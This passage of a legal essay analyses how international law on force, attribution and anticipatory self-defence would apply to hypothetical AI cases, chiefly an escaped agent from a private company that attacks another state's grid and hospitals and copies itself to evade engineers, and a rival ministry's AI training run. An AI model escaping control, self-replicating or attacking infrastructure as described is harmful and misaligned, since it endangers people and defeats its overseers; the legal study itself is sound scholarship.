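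Buchan reads the record of the Security Council debate differently. China said NATO had to take responsibility for the bombing, "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. In 1988 a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, apparently mistaking it for a fighter, and Buchan cites Iran's argument that such a mistake would not have made the act any less unlawful. He also rejects the argument that force must require intention because threats and coercion do. He says each rule has its own content. Violence, unlike coercion, can happen by accident and often does.

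Buchan gives most weight to what governments have recently published about cyber operations. None of these statements makes intention or negligence a condition for a breach of the ban. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to expected effects. These statements are better evidence than the embassy bombing, where, as Buchan concedes, no state named the rule it had in mind. But they are not conclusive, because a government that leaves intention out of a short policy paper may not have rejected it as a condition, and the United States listed intent among the relevant factors in 2012. Buchan's view is plausible and may well be gaining support, but most textbooks still disagree with it.

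### Causation

If intention is irrelevant, some other requirement has to keep states from being held responsible for every freak accident. Buchan proposes causation, which he divides into factual and legal causation.

The factual part is the "but for" test, under which a state's conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If a surveillance drone crashes on a village, the crash would not have happened but for the decision to fly it. The test fails where several causes were each enough to produce the harm. In the third-state case, the copies in the commercial data centre and the copies on the company's campus can each keep the attack going, so nobody can say the grid would have survived without the third state's data centre. The original release of the agent is still a "but for" cause of the whole attack.

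Legal causation limits how far a state's responsibility extends along the chain of events. International courts have variously asked whether the harm was direct, proximate or foreseeable. Buchan finds directness too narrow for technology with knock-on effects and proximity too vague. He prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have expected the violent effects. If a state flies a drone into a forecast storm, it is responsible for the crash, but not if the forecast was good and the weather turned unexpectedly bad. This is stricter than a negligence test, because a state that took every reasonable precaution is still responsible if the harm was foreseeable. In another of his examples, a technician accidentally carries a Stuxnet-type program out of a sealed facility, and the state that planted it would be responsible for the damage elsewhere because such programs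 are known to escape.

Under this test, almost anything an AI system does counts as foreseeable if the state deployed it without knowing what it would do. Buchan extends this to systems that develop an ability to attack that nobody gave them, though as far as he knew, the technology was not yet that advanced. After the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a government would struggle to call such behaviour unforeseeable.

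If the host's defence ministry had released the agent in the runaway-system case, Buchan's test would probably make the host responsible for a use of force against the acting state, because the agent was built to break into networks and did so. But a private company released it, and Article 2(4) binds states, not companies. Buchan is explicit that one must establish that the conduct was the state's before considering what it caused. The company's carelessness therefore does not put the host in breach of the ban on force, however foreseeable the results were.

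### Intention and armed attack

Even if a state can use force unintentionally, it may not be able to commit an armed attack unintentionally. Marques, a doctoral researcher at Leeds Beckett University, thinks it can, because he reads the Nicaragua judgment as holding that an armed attack depends on an operation's scale and effects, not the intentions behind it.

The passage he relies on does not mention intentions, but it concerns a state that sends armed bands across a border, and a state that does this normally intends them to fight. Elsewhere in the judgment, the International Court of Justice said it was hard to decide whether certain Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica were armed attacks, because it knew very little about their circumstances "or their possible motivations". In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the United States relied partly on a mine that had damaged a ship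 in the Gulf. The Court observed that nobody had shown the mine was laid with the specific intention of harming that ship or other US vessels. Both passages suggest that purpose matters, at least as evidence. Several leading writers go further and treat intention as part of the definition of an armed attack. One of them is Tom Ruys, whom Buchan quotes as finding no express authority for an intention requirement in Article 2(4) itself.

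It is sensible to treat the two questions differently because a state that breaches the ban on force by accident owes an apology and compensation, while the victim of an armed attack may lawfully bomb the state that committed it. If every large malfunction were an armed attack, a faulty missile could give the state it hit the right to start a war.

One can reply that self-defence must also be necessary, and that once an accident is over there is nothing left to defend against. This reply works for the missile, but less well for an accident that continues, as in the runaway-system case, where the grid will fail in 18 hours whatever anybody intended. When an accident continues, though, the people in charge of the machines usually know about it. Buchan notes that a state may have hostile intent if it is virtually certain that violent effects will follow from its operation, even if it does not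 want them. The company knows that the agent is attacking hospitals and has decided to leave the power on. From then on the harm results partly from a human choice, and there is a good case for treating it as intended. But no court has taken the argument this far, and the choice is the company's, not the host state's.

### A tool, an armed group or a flood

The analysis so far treats the agent as a tool that somebody uses. Lawyers for the two states could describe it in other ways, and their choice may matter more than the number of deaths.

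The acting state could call the agent a *tool*, making whoever built and released it responsible for what it does, as an army is responsible for a missile that goes off course. Antunes explains in *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security* that, under the law of state responsibility, the more freely a group acts, the harder it is to attribute its conduct to the state that supports it. He distinguishes between operational autonomy, meaning that a group has its own weapons, information and training, and functional autonomy, meaning that it decides for itself how to use them, which is mainly what prevents attribution. He thinks the word "autonomous" is misleading for machines, because lawyers developed the concept for people and territories, and he warns that states could deploy "autonomous" AI to escape responsibility, much as some already use private military companies.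 Calling the system a tool closes that loophole, but the label fits less well once the system has escaped, since the company in the runaway-system case looks more like a careless owner than an attacker.

The acting state could instead compare the agent to a *non-state armed group* and treat the agent itself as the attacker. Some people already think about escaped AI this way. According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Jon Truby has asked in TIME how diplomacy with an escaped superintelligence might work, and who could legitimately speak for humanity. Article 51 does not specify who must carry out an armed attack. Some lawyers argue that whether an armed attack has occurred is a question of fact and the attacker's legal status is irrelevant, in which case software could qualify. But the armed groups that states have fought in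 self-defence consisted of people who had chosen to fight and who could surrender or stand trial. Governments that extended self-defence to al-Qaeda were not agreeing to extend it to a computer program, and none appears to have done so since.

The host will prefer to call the agent a *hazard*, like a privately owned dam that bursts because its owner neglected it. If the flood killed 5,000 people in the country downstream, it would be a far worse disaster than the one in the runaway-system case, but nobody would call it an armed attack, and the downstream state could not bomb a second leaking dam in self-defence. If the agent is legally like the flood, Article 51 does not apply, however many hospitals are down and however slowly the host acts, because there is no attacker for the host to suppress. The acting state could still complain that the host had failed to take care. Just Security describes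 what it calls an arguable duty to prevent or mitigate harm abroad from AI agents on a state's territory, including harm from malfunctions. The acting state could also plead necessity under Article 25, but that plea probably cannot excuse force, so the state might have no lawful basis for an air strike even as its grid failed.

The comparison with a flood somewhat understates the acting state's case because the agent, unlike water, looks for weak points in a hospital's network and copies itself to other machines when engineers try to stop it. Calling the agent an armed group captures this better, but it requires states to recognise a new kind of attacker during an emergency. Under present law, the acting state does best to call the agent a tool, because courts already know how to treat weapons, but it must then say whose weapon the agent is.

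### When private conduct becomes a state's

Attribution is easy in the rival-project case. A defence ministry is an organ of the state, and under the Articles on State Responsibility the state is responsible for everything its organs do in that capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If the ministry's system attacked another country against orders, the host could not escape responsibility by blaming a disobedient official. The only difficulty in this case is whether an armed attack has occurred yet.

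A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. Article 8 makes an exception if the company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Mačák argues that these are three separate tests and that meeting any one is enough. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras but was not responsible for their atrocities, because it had not directed or controlled the particular operations in which they were committed. According to Antunes, no non-state group has ever met this test, known as *effective control*. Subsidising the company in the runaway-system case, or selling it cheap electricity, would therefore not make the host responsible for the attack. Nor would a government contract to build the agent, unless officials directed the operation that went wrong.

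Under Article 11, a state is also responsible for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The best-known example is the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, which students began and Iran's government then endorsed. If the host's president announced that the acting state deserved its blackout and that the agent should keep running, the host would come close to adopting the agent's conduct. Instead, the host has expressed regret and opened an investigation, and delay by itself does not amount to adoption.

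Tracing the attack to the campus does not settle whether it is attributable to a state. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) distinguishes several types of attribution and treats the burden and standard of proof separately from the legal rules. An engineer can show which building the traffic comes from, but legal attribution depends on who the attacker was acting for, and here the system seems to have been acting for nobody.

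### Self-defence against private attackers

If the attack is not attributable to the host state, the acting state has to argue that Article 51 covers attacks by private actors. *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* (O'Connell, Tams and Tladi, 2019) calls this one of the major debates of contemporary international law.

The Court has been reluctant to accept that attacks by non-state groups can trigger the right of self-defence. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the West Bank, it described Article 51 as covering an armed attack by one state against another, and noted that Israel did not attribute the attacks on it to any foreign state. It also relied on the attacks having come from territory that Israel controlled, so one can read the opinion narrowly. A year later, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it rejected Uganda's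 claim of self-defence because the rebel attacks on Uganda were not attributable to the Congo. It then declined to decide whether states may ever defend themselves against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Judges Kooijmans and Simma criticised it for avoiding the question, and argued that a state can have the right to defend itself even when no other state is behind the attack.

Governments are divided too. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence without naming any state as the attacker. In its 2011 reply on the Cyber Policy Portal, the United States said that the right applies whether or not the attacker is a state. Brazil's official position, which appears in CCDCOE's *Self defence*, is that private attacks may be serious crimes but are not armed attacks unless a state is behind them. Brazil adds that attribution is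 so difficult in cyberspace that nobody may be able to check for abuse, and that states could slide into constant low-level military action outside the UN system. That worry is even stronger for AI agents, whose operators may not understand what the agents have done.

### The unwilling-or-unable doctrine

States that accept self-defence against private attackers still have to explain why they may use force in a country that has not attacked them. Their usual answer is the *unwilling or unable* doctrine, under which the victim of an armed attack may use force against the attackers on the host state's territory, without its consent, if the host will not or cannot stop them. The doctrine does not make the host an attacker, so the victim may target only the private attackers. In the runaway-system case, the victim could target the agent and the machines it runs on, but not the host's army.

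Terranova traces the practice through several decades. South Africa used such reasoning to justify raids into Zambia in 1980, as did Israel for its actions in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey for its actions in northern Iraq in 1996. Turkey said that the Iraqi government had lost control of the area. The United States relied on the same reasoning to justify killing Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. In 2014 and 2015 the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey used versions of it in letters to the Security Council about operations against Islamic State in Syria.

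Supporters argue that without the doctrine, a state could be under attack and have no lawful way to stop it. Critics point out that states subjected to such operations nearly always protest. Syria called the strikes on its territory violations of its sovereignty, and Brazil rejects the doctrine outright. Governments are also inconsistent. Iran has struck Kurdish groups in Iraq on similar grounds but condemned US and British strikes on the Houthis as a violation of Yemen's sovereignty. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes the doctrine as legally contested but at least an attempt to work within the law. It contrasts this with the US raid on Caracas in January 2026, which Washington presented as law enforcement. About a dozen governments support the doctrine and many others have taken no public position, so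 states can invoke it, but it is not settled law.

The test for whether a host state is unable to act is also vague. Terranova lists factors that lawyers have used to judge this. They include the state's record of preventing attacks from its territory, any pattern of border clashes, its response to earlier attacks, its general reputation for obeying international law, and its resources for dealing with the attacking group. Most of these factors are suited to a conflict that has gone on for months or years, and an AI agent that escaped five days ago would have no such history.

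Terranova is mainly concerned about poor countries. Few of them could stop a sophisticated AI attack from their territory, so the word "unable" would expose them to foreign force through no fault of their own. She proposes dropping it for AI and keeping only "unwilling". Her argument is about groups that use AI as a weapon, but it is even stronger for a system that nobody controls, since even the company that built it has failed to stop it. Under her proposal, the victim would have to endure an attack for as long as the host country was honestly trying and failing to end it.

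### A host that asks for 48 hours

Suppose that in the runaway-system case the host drops its four-day wait for a court hearing and promises to isolate the infected machines within 48 hours. The host is plainly willing to isolate them and able to do so, but too late, because the acting state's grid will have been down for 30 hours by then.

The acting state will argue that a host state is unable to stop an attack if it cannot stop it in time. This must be partly right, since a promise to arrest the attackers next year would not be enough. But if the speed of the attack alone determines how quickly the host must act, the doctrine becomes very broad. Software can do its damage in minutes, and no government with courts, police procedures and a duty to protect other customers' data can act that fast. Any state would then count as unable if the attack was fast enough, including rich, well-run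 states that Terranova's proposal was not designed for.

A better approach is to look at what the host does with the 48 hours. It could block traffic leaving the campus within minutes while it looks for the infected machines, or let engineers from the acting state watch and advise. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that a host which refuses a reasonable and effective plan of action may count as unwilling. A host that rejects every interim measure and asks only for patience fits that description. If the host accepts the measures and the attack continues anyway, the acting state has to argue that the host is "unable", a ground with less state practice behind it and stronger objections against it.

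In the case as originally described, the host offers no interim measure, so a state that accepts the doctrine could reasonably call the host unwilling. The acting state would still need to persuade others that a runaway program can commit an armed attack, because the doctrine applies only when there is an armed attack and covers only where the victim may defend itself.

### The third state

The third state is cooperating, so nobody could fairly call it unwilling. But it needs two days, and the acting state has 12 hours. If "unable" means unable in time, the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would let the acting state use force against a country that has done nothing wrong.

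State practice does not extend that far. In Syria and northern Iraq, governments relied on inability because the local authorities had lost control of the territory. Here the third state controls its territory. Its problem is technical, and the acting state might not be able to solve it any faster without cutting off emergency calls. Terranova's version of the doctrine and Brazil's position would both rule out force in this case.

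The acting state also has to consider the harm to the third state. If freezing the whole building kills enough people, the shutdown may itself meet the Nicaragua threshold for an armed attack, and the acting state could not claim that deaths it foresaw were accidental. The third state could then claim its own right of self-defence against the acting state.

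## How close an attack must be before a state may strike first

In the rival-project case no armed attack has occurred, so bombing the ministry's data centre could be self-defence only if an attack were close enough to justify acting first. Lawyers call this closeness *imminence*. Using force against an imminent attack is *anticipatory self-defence*, and using it against a less immediate danger is *preventive self-defence*. Governments disagree about where the line between the two falls, and some reject both.

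The dispute over how close an attack must be matters only for operations severe enough to count as force. Corn and Jensen note in Articles of War that it does not arise for data poisoning below that level, because the acting state does not need to claim self-defence.

### No force until an attack occurs

On the strictest view, a state may not use force until it has been attacked, because Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence only if an armed attack "occurs", not when one is merely threatened. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, contrasts two positions on this wording. Yoram Dinstein, who wrote a standard textbook on self-defence, concludes that Article 51 excludes preventive force, whatever the shortcomings of the Charter system. Thomas Franck thought that common sense was often a better guide than literalism, and that no law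 should make states wait for "a first, perhaps decisive, military strike".

The two positions are closer than they look, because Dinstein would allow a state to intercept an attack that is already under way. In his best-known example, the US Navy could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet in 1941 as it sailed towards Pearl Harbor. He rules out force against an enemy that has not yet set an attack in motion.

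Governments that favour the strict view mainly fear abuse. Outsiders can rarely check whether an attack was coming, though they can usually check whether one has happened, and weaker states expect to suffer most from the mistakes. In 2005 the Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than 100 members, said that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. The International Court of Justice avoided the question of whether a state may strike first in both the Nicaragua case and the case between the Congo and Uganda, though in the latter it said that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the Article's limits.

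According to Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine*, virtually all states and commentators accept that a state may strike first if an attack is certain and about to begin, for example when tanks are massing on its border to attack in the morning. "Virtually all" probably overstates the agreement, given the Non-Aligned Movement's position, but few governments have insisted that a state must wait for such an attack to begin.

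### The *Caroline*

The classic test for striking first comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837, rebels against the British authorities in Canada were camped by the Niagara River, and sympathetic Americans were using the ship to bring them weapons and supplies. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militia under British authority crossed to the American shore, set the ship on fire and cut it loose, and the current carried it over Niagara Falls. One American probably died, according to *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018), a review of Canadian law professor Craig Forcese's history of the incident.

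The United States called the raid an unprovoked attack on a neutral country. Britain replied that it had acted in self-defence because the American authorities had let the rebels operate from their territory. Sir George Arthur, a British colonial governor, wrote in 1838 that those authorities were "either unable or unwilling" to prevent aggression against Canada, which is nearly the wording of the modern doctrine. The dispute lasted for years and several times came close to war, especially when New York tried a British subject for murder over the raid, though a jury acquitted him.

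US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out the American position in an 1841 letter to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington (Kearley, *Raising the Caroline*). To justify its raid on the *Caroline*, he wrote, Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lord Ashburton, whom Britain sent to settle the dispute, accepted this principle in 1842, but the two governments never agreed on whether the raid had met it.

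Read strictly, Webster's formula allows a state to strike first in few cases other than an imminent attack, such as when tanks are at the border. It requires that the threat leave "no moment for deliberation", so a government that has spent a week discussing a foreign data centre would not meet this requirement. Leys, who uses the formula to assess autonomous weapons, describes it as the commonly accepted standard for anticipatory self-defence.

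The incident itself is a poor precedent for striking first, because by the time of the raid the rebels had occupied some Canadian territory and were shelling the mainland and the ships on the river. Forcese considers the raid "an effort to degrade a weeks-old attack and its expansion", and finds it "astonishing" that lawyers now cite it for anticipatory self-defence. Waxman agrees and admits he made the same mistake. Webster's words can still serve as a test, because governments have since adopted them, but the incident is not evidence that Britain and the United States agreed in 1842 on how to treat an enemy that had not yet attacked.

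The facts resemble the runaway-system case much more than the rival-project case. In the runaway-system case, too, the attack has already started, private parties on the host's territory are its source, and the host has failed to stop them. If the agent's conduct counts as an armed attack, the acting state is responding to an ongoing attack and does not have to prove that one is imminent.

Webster's wording is also ambiguous about what must be imminent. "Instant" describes the necessity of self-defence, not the attack. The Just Security article on Egan therefore argues that the need to use force must be imminent. The distinction usually makes no difference, since a state whose enemy attacks in the morning has to act by morning, but it matters a great deal if the last chance to prevent an attack comes months before the attack.

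### The last-window test

The *last-window test* builds on this second reading. Under it, an attack is imminent when waiting would lose the last chance to stop it. As Australia's attorney-general, Brandis gave the fullest government statement of the test in *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law* (2017). He said a state may act when the attacker is "clearly committed to launching an armed attack" and the victim will otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively. Popular versions of the test often leave out the first condition, the attacker's commitment.

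Brandis defended the test by imagining a cyberattack that could kill many people and take only a split second to launch. He argued that it would be absurd if the victim had no right to act before that split second. He also imagined terrorists who have hidden bombs in a country and can detonate them from abroad. Their phone traffic normally stops some time before a detonation, and it has just stopped, but nobody knows whether they usually wait hours or weeks. If the law required a known date, the government could do nothing.

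Brandis's final example, from the *Tallinn Manual*, is a logic bomb, malicious code that does its damage once certain conditions arise. In the example, someone has already inserted the code, the conditions are likely to arise, and the harm would be as grave as an armed attack. Brandis did not decide whether the attack becomes imminent as soon as the code is inserted, and thought it unwise to settle such questions in the abstract. His standard of proof is that a government needs a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack is imminent, and must consider all the available evidence.

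Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, had taken a similar position three months earlier. A UK government press release about his speech justified it partly on the grounds that terrorists could now quickly direct attacks that would once have taken months to plan. Wright argued that a state need not know an attack's target and timing before acting to stop it. Rights Watch (UK)'s *Most significant shift in a generation* objects that imminence has always required a specific and identifiable attack in the foreseeable future. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”—Part I* criticises the speech more narrowly, for not making clear whether the attack or the need to act must be imminent.

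The scholars Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer have proposed a looser version of the test. They argue that if a threat is "sufficiently probable" and severe, a state should be able to act even when the threat is far off, as long as force is necessary and proportionate. They concede that timing still matters in practice, because distant events are harder to predict and usually leave time for milder measures. They give no figure for "sufficiently probable", and they do not require the attacker to be clearly committed to attacking.

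### Bethlehem's factors

The 2012 principles in which Daniel Bethlehem dealt with unwilling hosts also cover imminence. They direct a government to look at the whole situation when it decides whether an attack is imminent, and they name five factors in particular:

- what kind of threat it faces, and how soon the threat could materialise;
- how probable an attack is;
- whether the attack would continue an armed campaign that is already under way;
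- how large the attack would probably be, and how much harm it would do if nobody acted;
- whether the government is likely to get another chance to act effectively with less incidental harm.

As the State Department's legal adviser, Egan adopted these factors for the United States in *International Law, Legal Diplomacy, and the Counter-ISIL Campaign* (2016). Britain and Australia endorsed them in the speeches by Wright and Brandis. Egan added that a government may consider an attack imminent without knowing where it will happen or exactly what form it will take, provided the government has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking so.

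The factors are looser than the last-window test as Brandis stated it, because none of them is required. A very large attack might make up for a modest probability, or a long record of violence might make up for uncertain timing. Bethlehem did not weight the factors, so two governments could apply them to the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”—Part II* calls on governments to separate the legal rules from questions of evidence, and criticizes both Bethlehem and Egan for mixing them. This mixing makes the probability factor ambiguous. It could mean that an attack must actually be coming, though a government may prove this with imperfect evidence, or that a mere chance of attack is enough to permit force.

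They were also written for a limited purpose. Bethlehem meant them for attacks by armed groups, and Egan applied them to the first use of force against such a group. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had no embassies, and both had already killed people and announced that they would kill more. A defence ministry that has attacked nobody and says its project is peaceful is a very different opponent. Just Security's article on Egan finds very few cases since 1945, if any, of a state using force in self-defence against an opponent that had not already attacked it.

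Egan was more permissive about opponents a state is already fighting. In the US view, once a state has lawfully used force against an armed group, it does not have to show imminence again before each later strike, as long as hostilities continue. In the third-state case, suppose some copies of the runaway system in the commercial data centre are dormant while copies elsewhere attack the grid. If governments treated the agent as they treat an armed group, the acting state would not need to prove that the dormant copies were about to become active. It would still have to answer what Egan calls the "where" question, which is hard because the third state is cooperating.

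### The American doctrine of 2002

A year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration claimed a much broader right in its National Security Strategy. It said the United States would act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed" and stop hostile states and terrorists before they could threaten it with weapons of mass destruction. The administration called this pre-emption, but most lawyers call it prevention, because pre-emption traditionally meant striking an enemy that was about to attack.

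In October 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US president, took the idea further. It concluded that a war against Iraq could be lawful anticipatory self-defence even if the probability of an Iraqi attack was "relatively low". The president also did not need information that a window of opportunity was closing. But the United States did not claim self-defence when it invaded Iraq the next year.

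Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had worked in the Bush administration, suggested in 2016 that Egan's position was virtually the same as the 2002 opinion's. Bethlehem replied that the difference was large, and the texts better support his view. Egan's factors require some basis for believing that a group will attack, and the groups he was discussing had shown that they would. The 2002 opinion would have permitted war against a state that might acquire a weapon and might then use it. Goldsmith still has a point, because Egan's factors have no set weights, and a government could give so much weight to the scale of a possible attack that its probability hardly mattered.

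A sixteen-member United Nations panel appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan gave the most influential answer in 2004. It accepted that a state may use proportionate force against an imminent attack that nothing else would stop. For threats that are not imminent, such as a hostile state acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons, it said governments should go to the Security Council, which can authorise force at any stage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, the US government had hoped the panel would widen the right of self-defence and feared it would limit that right to actual attacks, but the panel did neither.

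The panel gave two answers to the argument that some dangers are too terrible to wait for. First, if the Council refuses to act against a threat that is not imminent, there will "by definition" be time for persuasion, negotiation and deterrence, and the Council can consider force again later. Second, one state cannot have a right to strike early unless every state has it: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." The second answer applies to AI projects as much as to nuclear ones, but the first may not, because the last chance to stop an AI project might pass while it is still far from attacking anyone.

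### A training run that ends in ten days

Suppose that in the rival-project case the training run ends in ten days rather than 72 hours. After that, the ministry can copy the system to too many places for anyone to recall it. The acting state's analysts put the chance of uncontrollable harm at 20 per cent.

Before applying any test, a lawyer would divide that 20 per cent by cause. Perhaps there is a 5 per cent chance that the ministry orders an attack with the finished system, and a 15 per cent chance that the system escapes and does damage that nobody ordered. It is doubtful whether an accident can be an armed attack, so on a cautious view the chance of an armed attack is 5 per cent.

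The table counts the whole 20 per cent as the chance of an armed attack, which resolves that doubt in the acting state's favour. It also includes a weaker and a stronger version of the example. In the weaker version, the project is years from completion and the estimate is 2 per cent. In the stronger version, the acting state has intercepted a genuine order to attack its nuclear command networks as soon as the training ends.

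| Test | 2 per cent, years away | 20 per cent, ten days away | Ten days away, with an order to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No force until an attack occurs | No | No | No, unless the attack is already on its way |
| *Caroline* formula, read strictly | No | No | Only in the final hours |
| Last-window test, as Brandis states it | No | No, because nobody is clearly committed to an attack | Yes, when the last workable chance comes |
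| Akande and Liefländer's version | No | Open: depends on whether 20 per cent is "sufficiently probable" | Yes, when no later chance will remain |
| Bethlehem's factors | No | Probably not, though a government could argue otherwise | Probably yes, if the factors apply to states at all |
| 2002 US doctrine | Arguably yes | Yes | Yes |

The results differ in the middle column, at 20 per cent and ten days. The answer there depends on whether a state may strike because its chance to act is running out, even without evidence that somebody intends to attack. Everyone who accepts anticipatory self-defence could allow some response to the intercepted order, and only the 2002 doctrine gives any support for bombing a project that is years away.

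Under Brandis's test, the acting state may not strike first. It can prove that its last opportunity is near, but that meets only half of the test. A one-in-five estimate is also a problem under the standard of proof that Brandis shares with Egan, because it gives the state a reasonable and objective basis for thinking that an attack is possible but, if anything, also a reasonable basis for concluding that no attack will come.

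The acting state has a stronger case under Bethlehem's factors. The scale of the harm and the lack of later opportunities to act favour it, while the modest probability of an attack and the absence of earlier violence count against it. A sympathetic ally might accept the claim, but most governments probably would not, because they would have to infer a coming attack from a project that has so far produced no attack plan or hostile order.

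Even with the intercepted order, the last opportunity to act depends on the means used. If the acting state's air force can reach the data centre within six hours, its last opportunity comes late on the tenth day. If its hackers need three days to disable the cooling system, their last opportunity comes on the seventh. Applied literally, the last-window test would require the acting state to hold back its hackers on day seven because it could still send bombers on day ten. Bethlehem's last factor avoids this result by requiring the acting state to compare the harm that each opportunity would do, so it could use the hackers while they can still succeed.

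In the original rival-project case, the acting state has only 72 hours left to act, but its evidence is no better. Most analysts have only moderate confidence in their view, and nobody has found an order to attack. The shorter deadline helps only with the timing half of the last-window test, which the state could already meet.

### Does a fast emergency justify a looser test?

The best argument for loosening the test is that harm from an AI system may become visible only when it is too late to prevent. Armies take weeks to gather at a border, and satellites can photograph them. A finished AI system might look the same from outside on the day before it breaks into a nuclear command network as it did a month earlier. If the system has spread to thousands of machines by then, a right to strike that begins with the first visible act of attack would come too late to prevent the harm. Webster's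 formula depends on a state seeing the danger while it can still respond.

This is a good argument against requiring a known date of attack, but the last-window test doesn't require one. Under that test, a state may act before the split second in which a fast attack happens. The test does not resolve doubt about whether anyone will attack at all, which is the main problem in the ten-day example. Brandis's terrorists have planted their bombs, and the programmer of the logic bomb has put the code in place. In both cases somebody has already chosen a victim, and only the moment is unknown. The ministry, by contrast, has built something that, like most weapons, could be used against the acting state.

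Hendrycks and Khoja blur the legal and ordinary senses of "imminent" when they write of AI projects that rivals see as "imminent threats". The law of self-defence requires that an armed attack be imminent or, on the broader reading, that the need to stop one be imminent. A project that is frightening and will soon be finished may be an imminent threat in the ordinary sense without meeting either test.

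A defender of early strikes can reply that the attacker's commitment matters only as evidence that an attack is probable. If engineers could show with near certainty that a system would attack foreign power grids on its own after release, waiting for a minister to sign an order would seem perverse. This reply has some force, and Akande and Liefländer's version of the test could accommodate it. The acting state would still have to persuade others that damage without an attacker can count as an armed attack. It would also need near certainty, whereas the analysts in the example put the chance at one in five.

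Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, think better prediction could change the law. They imagine a machine in 2021 assessing a threat that may not materialise until 2029. It is now almost impossible to show that force in 2021 is a last resort, because so much could happen in eight years. But if the machine could work through every possible move, as a chess engine does, it could apply the last-resort test to the situation in 2029 and act in 2021 if that would do less harm. They acknowledge current law generally does not permit this.

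The proposal depends on forecasts far better than anything in the chess example. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, whereas a government can hide its plans and change them after an election. A more accurate forecast would not always strengthen the case for force. If the best possible model confirmed that the risk was exactly 20 per cent, the state considering a strike would be surer than before that the project would probably not cause the feared harm. Other governments would also have to trust a prediction they could not check, made by a machine belonging to the state that wanted to strike.

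Time pressure is a reason for caution. Leys describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had heard nothing from Moscow for two days and believed the Americans were trying to kill them. They had nuclear torpedoes and permission to use them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to fire them because he did not believe an attack was under way, and he was right. If the officers had asked only whether this was their last chance to fire, they might well have fired.

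### Probability times magnitude

Another way to defend a strike in the ten-day example is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size. If uncontrollable harm would kill a million people, a 20 per cent chance of it amounts to 200,000 expected deaths, compared with about 300 people who work at the data centre. On these figures, bombing it looks obligatory, and not just permissible.

The same calculation would justify the strike at any probability above 0.03 per cent. If the feared harm is the death of everyone alive, about eight billion people, one chance in 27 million would be enough. Hardly any government with an advanced AI project could prove that the project's risk was lower. Once the possible harm is large enough, the probability no longer limits when a state may strike. The "relatively low" probability in the 2002 opinion had the same problem.

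The calculation is also easy to reverse. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the strike starts a war that kills ten million people, it causes 500,000 expected deaths, more than twice the number it was meant to prevent. At 1 per cent the strike looks justified again, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between the two estimates. A legal rule that permits or forbids a strike depending on such a guess would restrain very few governments.

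The same reasoning could also apply to many projects at once. Suppose that ten projects around the world each carry an independent 20 per cent risk of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 89 per cent, and bombing one project reduces it to about 87 per cent. Reducing the risk substantially would require stopping nearly all of them, even though on average eight of the ten would not have caused a disaster.

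One of the ten might belong to the acting state. In the rival-project case, the host has already pointed out that the acting state is running a similar project. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage recognise that their reasoning applies to every side. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly to an American project close to superintelligence. This is a plausible forecast of how rivals behave, but as a rule of law it would give each of them a right to attack the others at about the same time.

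The acting state could answer that its own project is safer, but the host would say the same, and neither lets the other's inspectors in. A better answer would be to require a minimum probability, so that an attack's magnitude counted only once the attack was, for example, more likely than not. This would rule out most of the absurd results, but it would also rule out the strike in the ten-day example. No government has published such a figure.

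The last-window test could even favour the host. If the acting state has loaded its aircraft and ordered them to bomb the data centre on the tenth day, it is the only state in the example clearly committed to launching an armed attack. Unless the acting state has another legal basis for the raid, the host could argue that it may lawfully hit the airfields first.

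## How states have judged strikes on nuclear programmes, from Iraq in 1981 to Iran in 2026

No state has bombed an AI project to prevent its completion, but states have bombed nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran that had not yet produced a weapon. These strikes are the nearest precedents for the rival-project case, because the attacker feared what a technology would make possible and believed that an attack would soon be unable to stop the programme. Other governments' reactions are the best evidence of whether they accept a right to strike for that reason.

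### Osirak, 1981

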